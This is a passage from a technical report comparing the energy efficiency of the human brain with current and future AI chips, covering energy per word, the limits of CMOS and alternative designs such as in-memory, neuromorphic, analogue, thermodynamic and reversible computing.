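Instead of comparing the brain with a theoretical minimum, a forecaster can compare it with existing chips. Olin-Ammentorp divides the number of synaptic events by the energy of the whole brain:

> 0.7 spikes per second × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule

Olin-Ammentorp examined a survey of 170 AI chips. Most were below even the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reached or passed it. The GB200's rated efficiency is also above it, but the chip achieved only 0.45 trillion FLOP per joule with Kimi. If one synaptic event is worth one FLOP, the brain does 8 to 80 times as much per joule as the GB200 did with Kimi. If an event is worth two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, the brain does 16 to 160 times as much.

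The brain's figure is less certain than this range suggests. With Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, it falls to between 0.8 and 8 trillion events per joule. Counting only the 20% of events in which the synapse releases transmitter lowers the bottom of the range to 0.16 trillion, which the GB200 beats even in real work. Counting every event and using Quanta Magazine's average of 4 spikes per second raises the top of the range to 200 trillion.

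### Energy per word

A comparison by output avoids having to decide what a synaptic event is worth. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so

> 20 joules per second ÷ 3.3 words per second = 6 joules per word

This works out to 12 joules per word for someone speaking at 100 words a minute and 4 joules per word at 300 words a minute. Olin-Ammentorp compared these figures with ML.Energy's measurements of 12 language models, assuming two tokens per word, and found that the models used less energy per word than people do.

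Whether that holds depends on how the operator runs the model and what the user asks of it. The table shows the measurements and estimates of today's models, recalculated at both Epoch AI's 1.33 tokens per word and Olin-Ammentorp's two. The Qwen figures cover only the chips, while the Kimi figures also include the server and cooling.

| Model and conditions | Joules per word at 1.33 tokens | Joules per word at 2 tokens |
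|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, conversation, large batch | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K2.6, well-tuned rack, 8,000-token prompt | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Same rack, 25,000-token prompt | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Same rack, 128,000-token prompt | 17 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.6, SemiAnalysis measurement, 8,000-token prompt | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Whole rack serving one user | 890 | 1,340 |
| Qwen with hidden reasoning | 4.6 | 6.9 |

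Batch size has the largest effect. The GB200 rack uses 670 joules during its fixed delay. To bring that below 6 joules per word, it must spread the energy over at least 150 requests at 1.33 tokens per word, or 225 at two tokens per word. The energy used to read the weights and the cache raises both minimums. A smaller model on a single chip is less sensitive to batch size. Even if small batches made the conversational Qwen model use five times as much energy, it would need only 1 to 1.5 joules per word.

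Long prompts also reverse the result, but only if the person already knows the material and doesn't have to read it. A 128,000-token prompt is about 96,000 words, at 1.33 tokens per word. Someone who read it at 200 words a minute would need eight hours, and their brain would use about 580,000 joules. The rack uses about 13,000 joules to read the prompt and write a 1,000-token answer, about one forty-fifth as much.

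Hidden reasoning brings the model's energy use per word close to a person's. The Qwen model's conversational answers are about 630 tokens long. If the user sees only that many tokens of a 2,192-joule reasoning answer, each visible word takes 4.6 or 6.9 joules, depending on the number of tokens per word. Including the rest of the data centre's power would put both figures above the person's 6 joules. But that 6-joule figure is for someone who talks nonstop, so it leaves out the energy people use to think before they write.

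Comparing energy use over a whole task includes the thinking done by both the brain and the model. A brain uses about 580,000 joules in eight hours. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens for software work that takes a person eight hours. If these are all output tokens and each takes 1 to 4 joules, as for Kimi, the work takes 800,000 to 32 million joules, or 1.4 to 56 times what the brain uses. The model therefore compares less well with the brain on long tasks than it does per word.

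These results also depend on how much of the person's energy one counts. Olin-Ammentorp includes the brain's entire 20 watts because a person can't switch off the parts that aren't working on words. Counting only the extra watt that a demanding task requires would lower the human figure to 0.3 joules per word, and nearly every model in the table would use more than that. Counting the whole body's 100 watts would raise it to 30 joules, and only the rack with a single user would use more. With the body included, as the server and cooling are for the machine, GPT-5's eight hours of software work would take between 0.3 and 11 times the person's energy.

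### Memory and learning

Energy per word leaves out the features of the brain that are hardest to match with chips. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest memory among the 170 surveyed chips was 288 gigabytes, and storing as much as the brain does would fill 4 to 44 GB200 racks. Kimi K2.6 does useful work with only half a terabyte of weights, so much of the brain's capacity may be unnecessary for office work, though nobody has shown how much.

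The brain also uses this memory without batching. An average synapse receives a spike every 1.4 seconds, and the whole brain uses about 29 joules in that time. Reading 59 to 590 terabytes once from DRAM, at 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, would take 2,400 to 24,000 joules, or roughly 80 to 800 times as much. A data centre can share that energy among hundreds of users, but a robot that has to react to its own surroundings cannot. The brain's advantage is therefore larger over a robot's computer than over a data centre running a chat service.

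Energy per word also leaves out the energy used for learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. At 100 watts, that is about 22,000 kilowatt-hours. Training the largest models takes millions of kilowatt-hours, at least 45 times as much.

However, developers can copy a trained model, unlike a trained person, so many users can share the energy used to train it. A billion watt-hours of training, spread over ten trillion output tokens, adds 0.36 joules per token. The energy a person uses in their first 25 years, spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, adds about 275 watts to the power they use while working, nearly fourteen times the power of the brain. The comparison favours the person more when a job keeps requiring new knowledge that the model can acquire only through more training, especially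 if few other users need that knowledge.

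## Estimate the ceiling for conventional chips

The room left in CMOS determines how far the energy per operation can fall without a change of technology. Ho and colleagues estimated that room in 2023 with a calculation short enough to repeat by hand. They count two uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

> energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy a transistor loses when it switches, and N is the number of switches per FLOP. Each switch also charges one wire of length L and capacitance C per metre to a voltage V. The usual factor of ½ drops out because the wire discharges as well as charges.

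The inputs describe the best 4-bit chip that CMOS might allow, so most of them lie well beyond what present chips achieve.

| Input | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, joules per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| N, switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| C, farads per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| L, nanometres | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| V, volts | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.245 |

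The midpoints are geometric (the square root of low times high), which suits ranges that span a factor of ten or more.

### Where the ranges come from

Ho and colleagues start their estimate of the energy per switch from the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. They give it as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is the value of kT, and the correct figure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error hardly matters, because their range comes from earlier studies of what a reliable switch needs, which put the minimum between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The range in the table is 7 to 240 kT. The low end looks too optimistic, because thermal motion would flip a switch with an energy barrier of only 7 kT about once in 1,400 chances.

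The number of switches comes from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It has 16 AND gates (96 transistors), 8 full adders (224) and 4 half adders (48), for a total of 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, since engineers can usually save a few transistors by designing a circuit as a whole. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a typical cycle, which gives the low end of 30. The high end of 3,000 assumes that control logic raises the number of transistors tenfold and that all of them switch.

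They check that allowance against the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each FP16 operation it does per clock cycle. If a third of those are used for FP16 arithmetic, each operation takes about 49,000 transistors, about ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need.

Wire capacitance is now at the high end of its range, and the industry's roadmap shows no decline over the next 15 years. A better insulator between the wires could reduce it by a factor of four at most, and the candidates are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Thinner wires would also reduce it, but they have more resistance, which slows the signal. Wider spacing would as well, but it makes the chip larger, so signals have farther to travel, and at the H100's clock speed even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle. The low end of the range assumes a tenfold improvement that nobody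 has a clear way to make.

Ho and colleagues estimate today's length of wire per switch from the H100's power. At 700 watts and 1.83 billion cycles a second, the chip uses 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ joules per cycle. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, at about one volt, each must charge roughly 240 nanometres of wire. The paper prints 8 × 10¹¹ transistors at this step, but 240 nanometres follows from the correct figure of 8 × 10¹⁰. This length is five times the spacing of transistor gates in the newest manufacturing processes, and they assume the ratio will stay the same as transistors shrink. The high end of their range uses the roadmap's spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037. The low end uses a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, with gates about as wide as one repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

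Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its on current would be only four times its off current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel out the energy saved. Other studies put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and so leak current for longer. Studies also put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, because a transistor needs the extra voltage to deliver enough current. The range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts covers both estimates.

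The formula does not include leakage itself. By one published estimate, 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design would waste 520 watts when idle. The upright "fin" design that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s reduces this to about a hundredth of a watt. Leaving leakage out is reasonable at ordinary voltages but less safe at 0.1 volts.

### Multiplying it out

The midpoints give

> transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules
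>
> wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.245² ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues report about half as many, 4.7 × 10¹⁵. They repeatedly drew the inputs at random from their ranges and took the geometric mean of the results. This gives a lower efficiency than the midpoints do because the transistor and wire energies add. Suppose each has a midpoint of 1 unit, and the transistor energy is 10 in one draw and 0.1 in the next while the wire energy stays at 1. The totals are 11 and 1.1, and their geometric mean is 3.5, compared with 2 at the midpoints. High transistor draws raise the total by a larger factor than low draws reduce it, because the total can't fall below the wire energy. The simulation also lets capacitance, length and voltage vary together, which widens the spread.

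The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so one standard deviation around the central estimate runs from 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Raising the voltage from 0.245 to 0.5 volts, with every other input at its midpoint, lowers the result of the hand calculation from 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

### How much room is left

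The best-known result of the paper by Ho and colleagues is that CMOS energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold, or 50- to 1,000-fold in their summary. Because the H100 has no FP4 mode, the 200-fold figure depends on converting their FP4 ceiling to FP16. They assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide the ceiling by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Under the same assumption, the H100 would do 2.3 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, which no later Nvidia chip has reached.

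Newer chips have an FP4 mode, so the comparison no longer needs the conversion. The rates below come from NVIDIA, including its specifications for the 2026 Rubin chip, and exclude the higher rates that count operations skipped because they involve zeros. The 2,300-watt figure for Rubin's power comes from an unofficial source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

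| Chip | 4-bit operations per second | Watts | Operations per joule | Room below 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, running 4-bit numbers at its FP8 speed | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 700 | 2.9 × 10¹² | 1,600-fold |
| Blackwell (B200) | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 1,200 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 560-fold |
| Blackwell Ultra | 15 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 440-fold |
| Rubin | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 2,300 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold |

At real 4-bit rates, then, the room for improvement was much more than 200-fold in 2023, and it is still more than 200-fold after three years of progress. If Rubin used the 1,800 watts that Nvidia first announced, the factor would be 240. Nvidia also says that a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including the rest of the data centre, and gives a factor of about 340. Using Rubin's advertised 50 quadrillion operations per second gives 216, which makes the original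 figure seem to have held up, but that rate counts operations the chip skips because they involve zeros.

The assumption that speed rises with the square of the reduction in bits is the weak step. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, but the data that a chip must move to and from it grows only in proportion to that number. Under the assumption, going from 16 bits to 4 would raise the speed by a factor of 16, but it raises it by 8.75 on Rubin and about 4.4 on the B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

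Peak figures can also mislead about progress from one chip to the next. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) concludes that Rubin does not clearly do more operations per joule than the B200, because Rubin draws so much more power. But Sharma's figure for the B200, 4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, is more than twice what that chip's advertised peak and power imply.

Efficiency has improved less at 16 bits. The B200 does about 1.9 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule and Rubin 1.7 × 10¹², so the room below the 16-bit ceiling has shrunk only from 207-fold to around 160- or 170-fold. Nvidia designed Rubin for lower precision, so this is a harsh test. Still, between the H100 and Rubin, 4-bit efficiency rose fivefold while 16-bit efficiency rose by about a quarter, so most of the gain came from handling shorter number formats better. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*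 (2026) finds little or no room to shrink number formats further, so this source of gains is running out.

### When chips would reach the ceiling

The number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law, and every 2.7 years after that. Ho and colleagues also give about 2.7 years for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a faster pace for AI chips, a doubling every two years. Its November 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. The overview's example, a threefold gain from the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024, implies a doubling every 2.5 years.

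A 310-fold gain over Rubin, starting in 2026, takes 8.3 doublings. The table gives the year in which chips would reach the ceiling at each pace, for the central estimate and one standard deviation either way.

| Ceiling, FP4 operations per joule | Growth of 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2038 | 2042 |
| 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2043 | 2048 |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2048 | 2055 |

These dates are probably too early, because they are based on efficiency growing at its past rate up to the limit, and part of that past growth came from lower precision.

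### The case that little room remains

Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories thinks conventional CMOS has little room left to improve. In a 2023 talk, he and Edwards noted that the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the industry's shared projection, which then ran to 2037, projected only a twofold further gain. They thought another fourfold might be possible before thermal noise became a problem. Overall, they estimated a 2- to 12-fold gain by the early to mid 2030s, depending on how far chipmakers can lower the voltage.

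Most of the disagreement with Ho and colleagues is about how much the inputs can change. With the roadmap's values in the wire term, the length falls from 240 to 190 nanometres, the voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts and the capacitance stays the same. This cuts the energy per wire by a factor of 1.7, close to Frank and Edwards' twofold gain. At the midpoints, wires become five times shorter, capacitance falls by a factor of three and the voltage drops to 0.245 volts, which together cut the energy almost 130-fold. Reducing the number of switches contributes almost nothing. If a tenth of the H100's 49,000 transistors per FP16 operation switch each time, and a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth as many, the H100 already uses about 300 switches, the same as the midpoint.

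So the 200-fold figure depends on much lower voltages and much better wires, and there has been little recent sign of either. Lower voltage also makes transistors slower, so an operator needs more chips for the same work, and the hardware already costs far more than the electricity. Frank and Edwards calculate that conventional chips could gain 50-fold over 2022 at the most efficient voltage, but only when running very slowly and with so little energy per switch that thermal noise might disrupt them.

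There are two reasons not to treat the roadmap as a limit. First, it projects about 15 years ahead, and such projections have been wrong. Its predecessor in the early 2000s projected that leakage would become the main use of power by the end of that decade, which did not happen. Second, Frank and Edwards look only at basic circuits, while much of the past gain came from how engineers arranged them. Between 1997 and 2022, the efficiency of the leading American supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold. They estimate that better devices contributed a factor of 200 and better system design a factor of 208.

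Frank and Edwards' range seems the better starting point for the 2030s. Applied to Rubin, it gives 3 × 10¹³ to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FP4 operations per joule, before any gains from better layouts. The top of that range is 1/26 of Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which puts it two of their standard deviations below that estimate.

The choice also determines whether conventional chips can become more efficient than the brain. Frank and Edwards put the H100's 8-bit efficiency at about an eighth of the brain's, counting one operation per synaptic event, and conclude that CMOS will stop improving at about the brain's level. (They use the H100's peak rate when it skips zeros. Without skipping, the gap is about twelvefold.) At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, a chip would instead do 130 to 1,300 times as much per joule as the brain, by Olin-Ammentorp's count of synaptic events.

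### Memory and other omissions

Ho and colleagues define a conventional chip as one that keeps memory and arithmetic apart, but their wire term covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit because they want an upper bound. For inference, this omits a very large amount of energy. At 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, fetching one 4-bit weight from DRAM takes 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, the same energy as 94,000 FP4 operations at the ceiling.

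For Kimi K2.6, making arithmetic 560 times more efficient would cut the combined energy of arithmetic and memory only threefold. This assumes a rack serving 870 requests at a time, each with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. The rack processes nine tokens for every one it writes, which takes 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP without attention, or 0.07 joules at the B200's rated efficiency. Reading the weights adds 0.023 joules per output token, and rereading the cache adds 0.011. If chips reached the ceiling, the arithmetic would take about 0.0001 joules, but memory would still take 0.034. In decoding alone, memory already takes more than four times as much energy as arithmetic.

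FLOP per joule can also understate progress, since engineers can improve a system without making its arithmetic more energy-efficient. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, report that early samples of the Rubin rack delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek R1. The chips' rated FP4 operations per joule rose only 1.8-fold. Ibarra et al. credit the joint design of the whole rack for the larger gain. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

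This ceiling also leaves out power used outside the chip. Ostrovsky estimates that chips use less than half of an AI data centre's power. If that share stayed the same, the ceiling for a whole data centre would be less than half of 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

The estimate also applies only to digital chips that store their states as electric charge and lose the stored energy each time they switch. It excludes analogue circuits, in-memory computing, reversible logic, optical connections and carbon nanotube wires. Several of these are meant to reduce the energy uses that limit CMOS chips, mainly sending signals through wires and fetching data.

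## Assess chips that work differently

Engineers are building several kinds of chip that might exceed the efficiency limits of conventional chips. Announced energy savings range from 30% to more than ten-million-fold. The largest are calculations for hardware that did not yet exist, and the measured savings depend heavily on what the chip is compared with.

### Memory placed beside computation

IBM's NorthPole avoids fetching data from DRAM by spreading memory among its arithmetic units. Each chip has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory. A model's weights and KV cache are divided among many chips and stay in their memory, and only small intermediate results pass from one chip to the next.

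DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran IBM's Granite model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 84 of these chips in six servers. Prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens each, and 28 users shared the system. It wrote 9,552 tokens a second, including the time to read the prompts. The servers drew 10.0 kilowatts with their processors and fans, so

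> 10,000 joules per second ÷ 9,552 tokens per second ≈ 1.05 joules per output token

The model lost no accuracy. After retraining at lower precision it averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, against 56.4 for the original.

DeBole and colleagues give no GPU figure for comparison. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on an Nvidia chip, or 0.2 to 0.3 joules including the rest of the data centre. NorthPole therefore used three to five times as much energy per token on a model a quarter of the size. But the Nvidia chip was handling up to 512 conversations at once, while NorthPole gave each user about 357 tokens a second. GPUs use much more energy per token when they serve each user faster, so NorthPole might well use less energy than a GPU at that speed. NorthPole is also made with an older manufacturing process.

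Memory limits NorthPole's efficiency. The Granite model runs as a chain of about 80 stages, and each request occupies one stage at a time while the system generates text. With 28 users, at most about a third of the stages are busy, but the chips have no room for more users' caches. When the text was twice as long, only 14 users fitted, which doubles the energy per token to about 2.1 joules if the power stays the same.

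Smaller models use much less energy per token. A 3-billion-parameter version of Granite fits in one server with 16 cards. It produced 28,356 tokens a second while the cards drew 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. If the whole server drew as much power as each of the six in the larger test, the figure would be 0.06 joules, still a small fraction of what the 8-billion-parameter model needs. Larger models need many more cards. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters would need 440, and the weights of Kimi K2.6 alone would fill about 2,600 cards, or nine racks. The same weights take up 4% of the fast memory in one GB200 rack.

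A less drastic approach adds simple arithmetic units to ordinary DRAM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a Samsung memory chip whose built-in units can read data four times as fast as the chip can send it out. AttAcc, a research design, runs only the attention step in such memory and the rest on a GPU. Attention suits this memory because batching requests doesn't reduce how much cache must be read for each one. For a model with 175 billion parameters, AttAcc improved energy efficiency by up to 2.67 times over a conventional system with the same memory capacity. The gain is modest, but it applies to large models. However, the arithmetic units take up space that could have held data.

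### A language model on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 also keeps memory beside computation. Its cores imitate neurons by sending a message only when they have a non-zero value to send, so inactive parts of a network use little energy. SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, combines this event-driven signalling with circuits for ordinary neural networks.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to the chip. Every weight in a given layer is −c, 0 or +c, so the model can add and subtract where other models multiply. It also replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size, so it needs no cache that grows with the text.

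The model has 24 blocks. The researchers first ran one block on one chip and used its speed and power to estimate that the whole model would use 0.059 joules per written token. They then ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips and measured 0.405 joules, about seven times as much. Speed fell from 71 to 41.5 tokens a second, partly because the chips had to communicate, and power rose from about 4 watts to 17. Each new token must pass through every block before the next can start, so when the model writes for one user, 23 of the 24 chips are idle but still drawing power. Reading a prompt keeps all the chips busy, and it took only 0.0037 joules per token.

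The table compares these results with several alternatives. The figures for the Jetson (a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices) and the H100 are for texts of 1,000 tokens.

| Hardware | Parameters | Requests at once | Joules per written token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, estimate from one chip | 370 million | 1 | 0.059 |
| Loihi 2, measured on 24 chips | 370 million | 1 | 0.405 |
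| Jetson, ordinary language model | 400 million | 1 | 0.72 |
| H100, ordinary language model | 370 million | 1 | 5.6 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 370 million | 1 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia data-centre chip, Qwen | 32 billion | up to 512 | 0.15 |

Loihi 2 therefore uses 1.8, 14 or 25 times less energy, depending on which single-request result is used. The two larger factors come from comparisons with an H100, which is mostly idle when it serves a single request. With a full batch, an Nvidia chip ran a model 86 times larger on less than half the energy per token. The Jetson is the fair comparison for Loihi 2 because a robot usually has only one request to process.

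Even the 1.8-fold saving may be too high. The Loihi 2 system left out the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers. In preliminary tests, the output layer needed seven more chips. If power rose in proportion, each token would take 0.52 joules, and the saving over the Jetson would shrink to 1.4-fold. The comparison also used 16-bit (FP16) models on the Jetson but 8-bit weights on Loihi 2. An 8-bit model on the Jetson would read half as many bytes for each token, which might eliminate the remaining saving.

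The Loihi 2 model was less accurate, averaging 39.6 on six language tests, compared with 41.1 for an ordinary model of the same size and 51.1 for a Qwen model with 500 million parameters. Abreu and colleagues expect that better training could close most of the gap with Qwen, so that gap is weak evidence about the hardware.

The H100 GPU uses less energy than Loihi 2 on long prompts. Loihi 2 uses the same energy per prompt token at any length, but when the H100 ran the same model, its energy per token fell from 0.0061 joules with 500 tokens to 0.0009 with 16,000, a quarter of Loihi 2's figure.

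*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a larger saving for language models on several Loihi 2 chips, which used up to ten times less energy than GPUs in small devices. A tenfold saving on the Jetson figure in the table would mean 0.07 joules per token, which is close to the estimate from one chip and far below the measurement on 24 chips.

These savings also shrink when the network spikes more often, because routing the spikes uses energy. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds the most reliable savings in always-on sensors that rarely detect anything. According to Patel and Singh, the largest spiking language models are still a hundred to a thousand times smaller than commercial models.

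### Multiplying with currents or light

An analogue memory array stores each weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. The array therefore multiplies and adds without fetching weights or switching a digital multiplier.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip must convert numbers to voltages on the way in and currents to numbers on the way out. Olin-Ammentorp argues that these conversions, together with efficient 4-bit and 8-bit digital arithmetic, have reduced the advantage considerably. The gain also depends on how much of the model the arrays can hold. Suppose the arrays do their part of the work with a hundredth of the energy. If that part used 90% of the original energy, the total falls to 0.1 + 0.009 of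 what it was, a ninefold gain. If it used half, the gain is less than twofold.

*ASSERT* (2026) cites AIG-CIM, an image-generation system that computes inside memory, as more than 100 times as fast and energy-efficient as the RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. That result can't be carried over to a language model on a current chip. *ASSERT* itself proposes a way for image models to tolerate the persistent errors that analogue arrays introduce, a problem digital chips don't have.

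Optical computing has similar weaknesses. A mesh of tiny light paths can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix as light passes through it, and the multiplication itself takes very little energy. But Patel and Singh point out that noise limits the precision, lasers and detectors need converters at both ends, and the signal usually has to return to electronics for the non-linear steps between multiplications. There is also no practical optical memory, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for weights and caches to arrive from DRAM. Patel and Singh cite a modelling study in which optical computing saved energy mainly for large models with large batches, because the energy used by each conversion is spread over many multiplications.

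Optical links are closer to wide use. They replace the metal connections between chips without changing how the chips do arithmetic, so they reduce the energy used to move data over longer distances. Lightmatter, which also designed an optical processor, has lately concentrated on links. In 2025 it announced one with a specified bandwidth of 114 trillion bits a second, but that figure doesn't show how much energy a whole data centre would save.

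### Chips wired for one model

A chip that will only run one model can have the weights built into its circuits, so it never has to load them. The startup Taalas built Llama 3.1 8B into a chip called HC1. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) cites a reported speed of about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times faster than GPUs running the same model, with about a tenth of the power.

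If both ratios applied to total output, each token would take a hundredth of the energy. But the speed figure is per user, and a GPU can serve many users at once, so the saving per token may be much smaller. A design called HNLPU, which stores weights in the pattern of a chip's metal wiring, is predicted to achieve a thousandfold gain over GPUs.

The drawback is that a new model needs a new chip. Operators spread the price of a GPU over several years and several generations of models, while the owner of an HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B. Wiring a model into a chip makes most sense for tasks for which an old model remains good enough.

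### Sampling with thermal noise

Ordinary chips use energy to suppress thermal noise, then use more to calculate random numbers. Extropic, an American startup, uses the noise itself as a source of randomness. Its basic circuit, the pbit, flickers between 0 and 1, and signals from neighbouring pbits change the odds of each. Training adjusts the connections between pbits until the patterns of 0s and 1s across the network resemble, for example, images of clothing.

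Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced Z1, a chip with 269,568 pbits that should use less than one watt. The company had sent the design to the factory by the summer of 2026 and planned to give early users access in 2027, so its claim of up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs on suitable work is a projection. The research behind it, *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* by Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), analysed a proposed system, and the test was a simple image-generation benchmark, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*.

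Z1 has 215,904 adjustable connections, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 37,000 times as many parameters. The cluster of a billion pbits that Extropic plans for 2027 would have roughly 800 million connections. Z1 also uses far more energy per update than the thermal limit. If the whole chip runs on one watt and every pbit updates 50 million times a second, each update takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 18 million kT.

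Projected advantages for related machines are even larger. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates a more than ten-million-fold advantage over a digital network, for a computer that exists only as a model. Normal Computing has sent CN101, a chip for random sampling and linear algebra, to the factory, and plans to reach video generation in late 2027 or early 2028.

None of this transfers easily to office work. A language model does billions of multiplications to calculate the probability of each possible next token, then makes one random choice. Hardware that makes random choices efficiently would save almost nothing unless researchers also developed a good language model that worked mostly by sampling.

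### Reversible circuits

Vaire, a British startup, built a reversible test chip called Ice River, which recovers some of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat. In the company's own test, the chip used about 30% less energy than a traditional chip for the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors. If the factor is the energy the circuit would have used without recovery divided by the energy it did use, the savings are 29% and 44%. The adder result matches the 30%. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire said in May 2025 its technology could halve the electricity used for many computations, and the capacitor result is closer to that. The adder is the better guide because capacitors store charge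 but don't calculate anything.

A factor of 1.41 is about what conventional AI chips gain in a year at Epoch AI's faster rate. The test is still important as a proof of concept. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own energy-recycling power supply, and that neither can reuse a meaningful amount of energy alone. DeBenedictis considers Ice River much closer to a useful reversible chip than anything before it.

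Vaire told eeNews Europe that it had kept the logic on its first chip simple, with adders and circuits that shift bits along, and that its second would aim for competitive speed, power and size. Ice River runs at 500 million cycles a second, about a quarter of the H100's rate. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, a Sandia News article from the lab where Frank worked on reversible computing, presents simulations of a simple circuit. Getting from circuits like these to an AI chip would take much more development.

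### Dense memory or sparse signals

Researchers who take the brain as a model disagree about which of its features to copy. Olin-Ammentorp argues against focusing on more energy-efficient multiplication. Chipmakers are already closing the remaining gap in energy per synaptic event, and on current trends digital multiplication could match the brain within a decade. The brain has a much larger lead in memory density and the energy efficiency of learning.

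Existing brain-like machines support the point about memory. Darwin Monkey, a Chinese system with 960 chips, has 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses and uses a hundredth of the power. Olin-Ammentorp suggests storing a model's long-term knowledge in flash memory, which manufacturers can stack in many layers. Flash wears out when rewritten often, but a model's basic weights rarely change. More durable memory could hold what the system learns from day to day. Such a machine could work efficiently for one user, without batching.

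If a public chatbot could change its weights in response to conversations, malicious users might be able to undo its safety training. Olin-Ammentorp therefore recommends continual learning only for some uses, such as machines whose surroundings or sensors change.

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, put more weight on sparse signalling. Only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire at any moment, whereas a GPU processes large blocks of numbers whether or not they matter for the task. They argue that sparse, event-driven chips would save energy on both computation and communication. These chips would also give off less heat, so engineers could stack memory and arithmetic units in three dimensions without overheating. Their goal for the next 10 to 20 years is a machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt.

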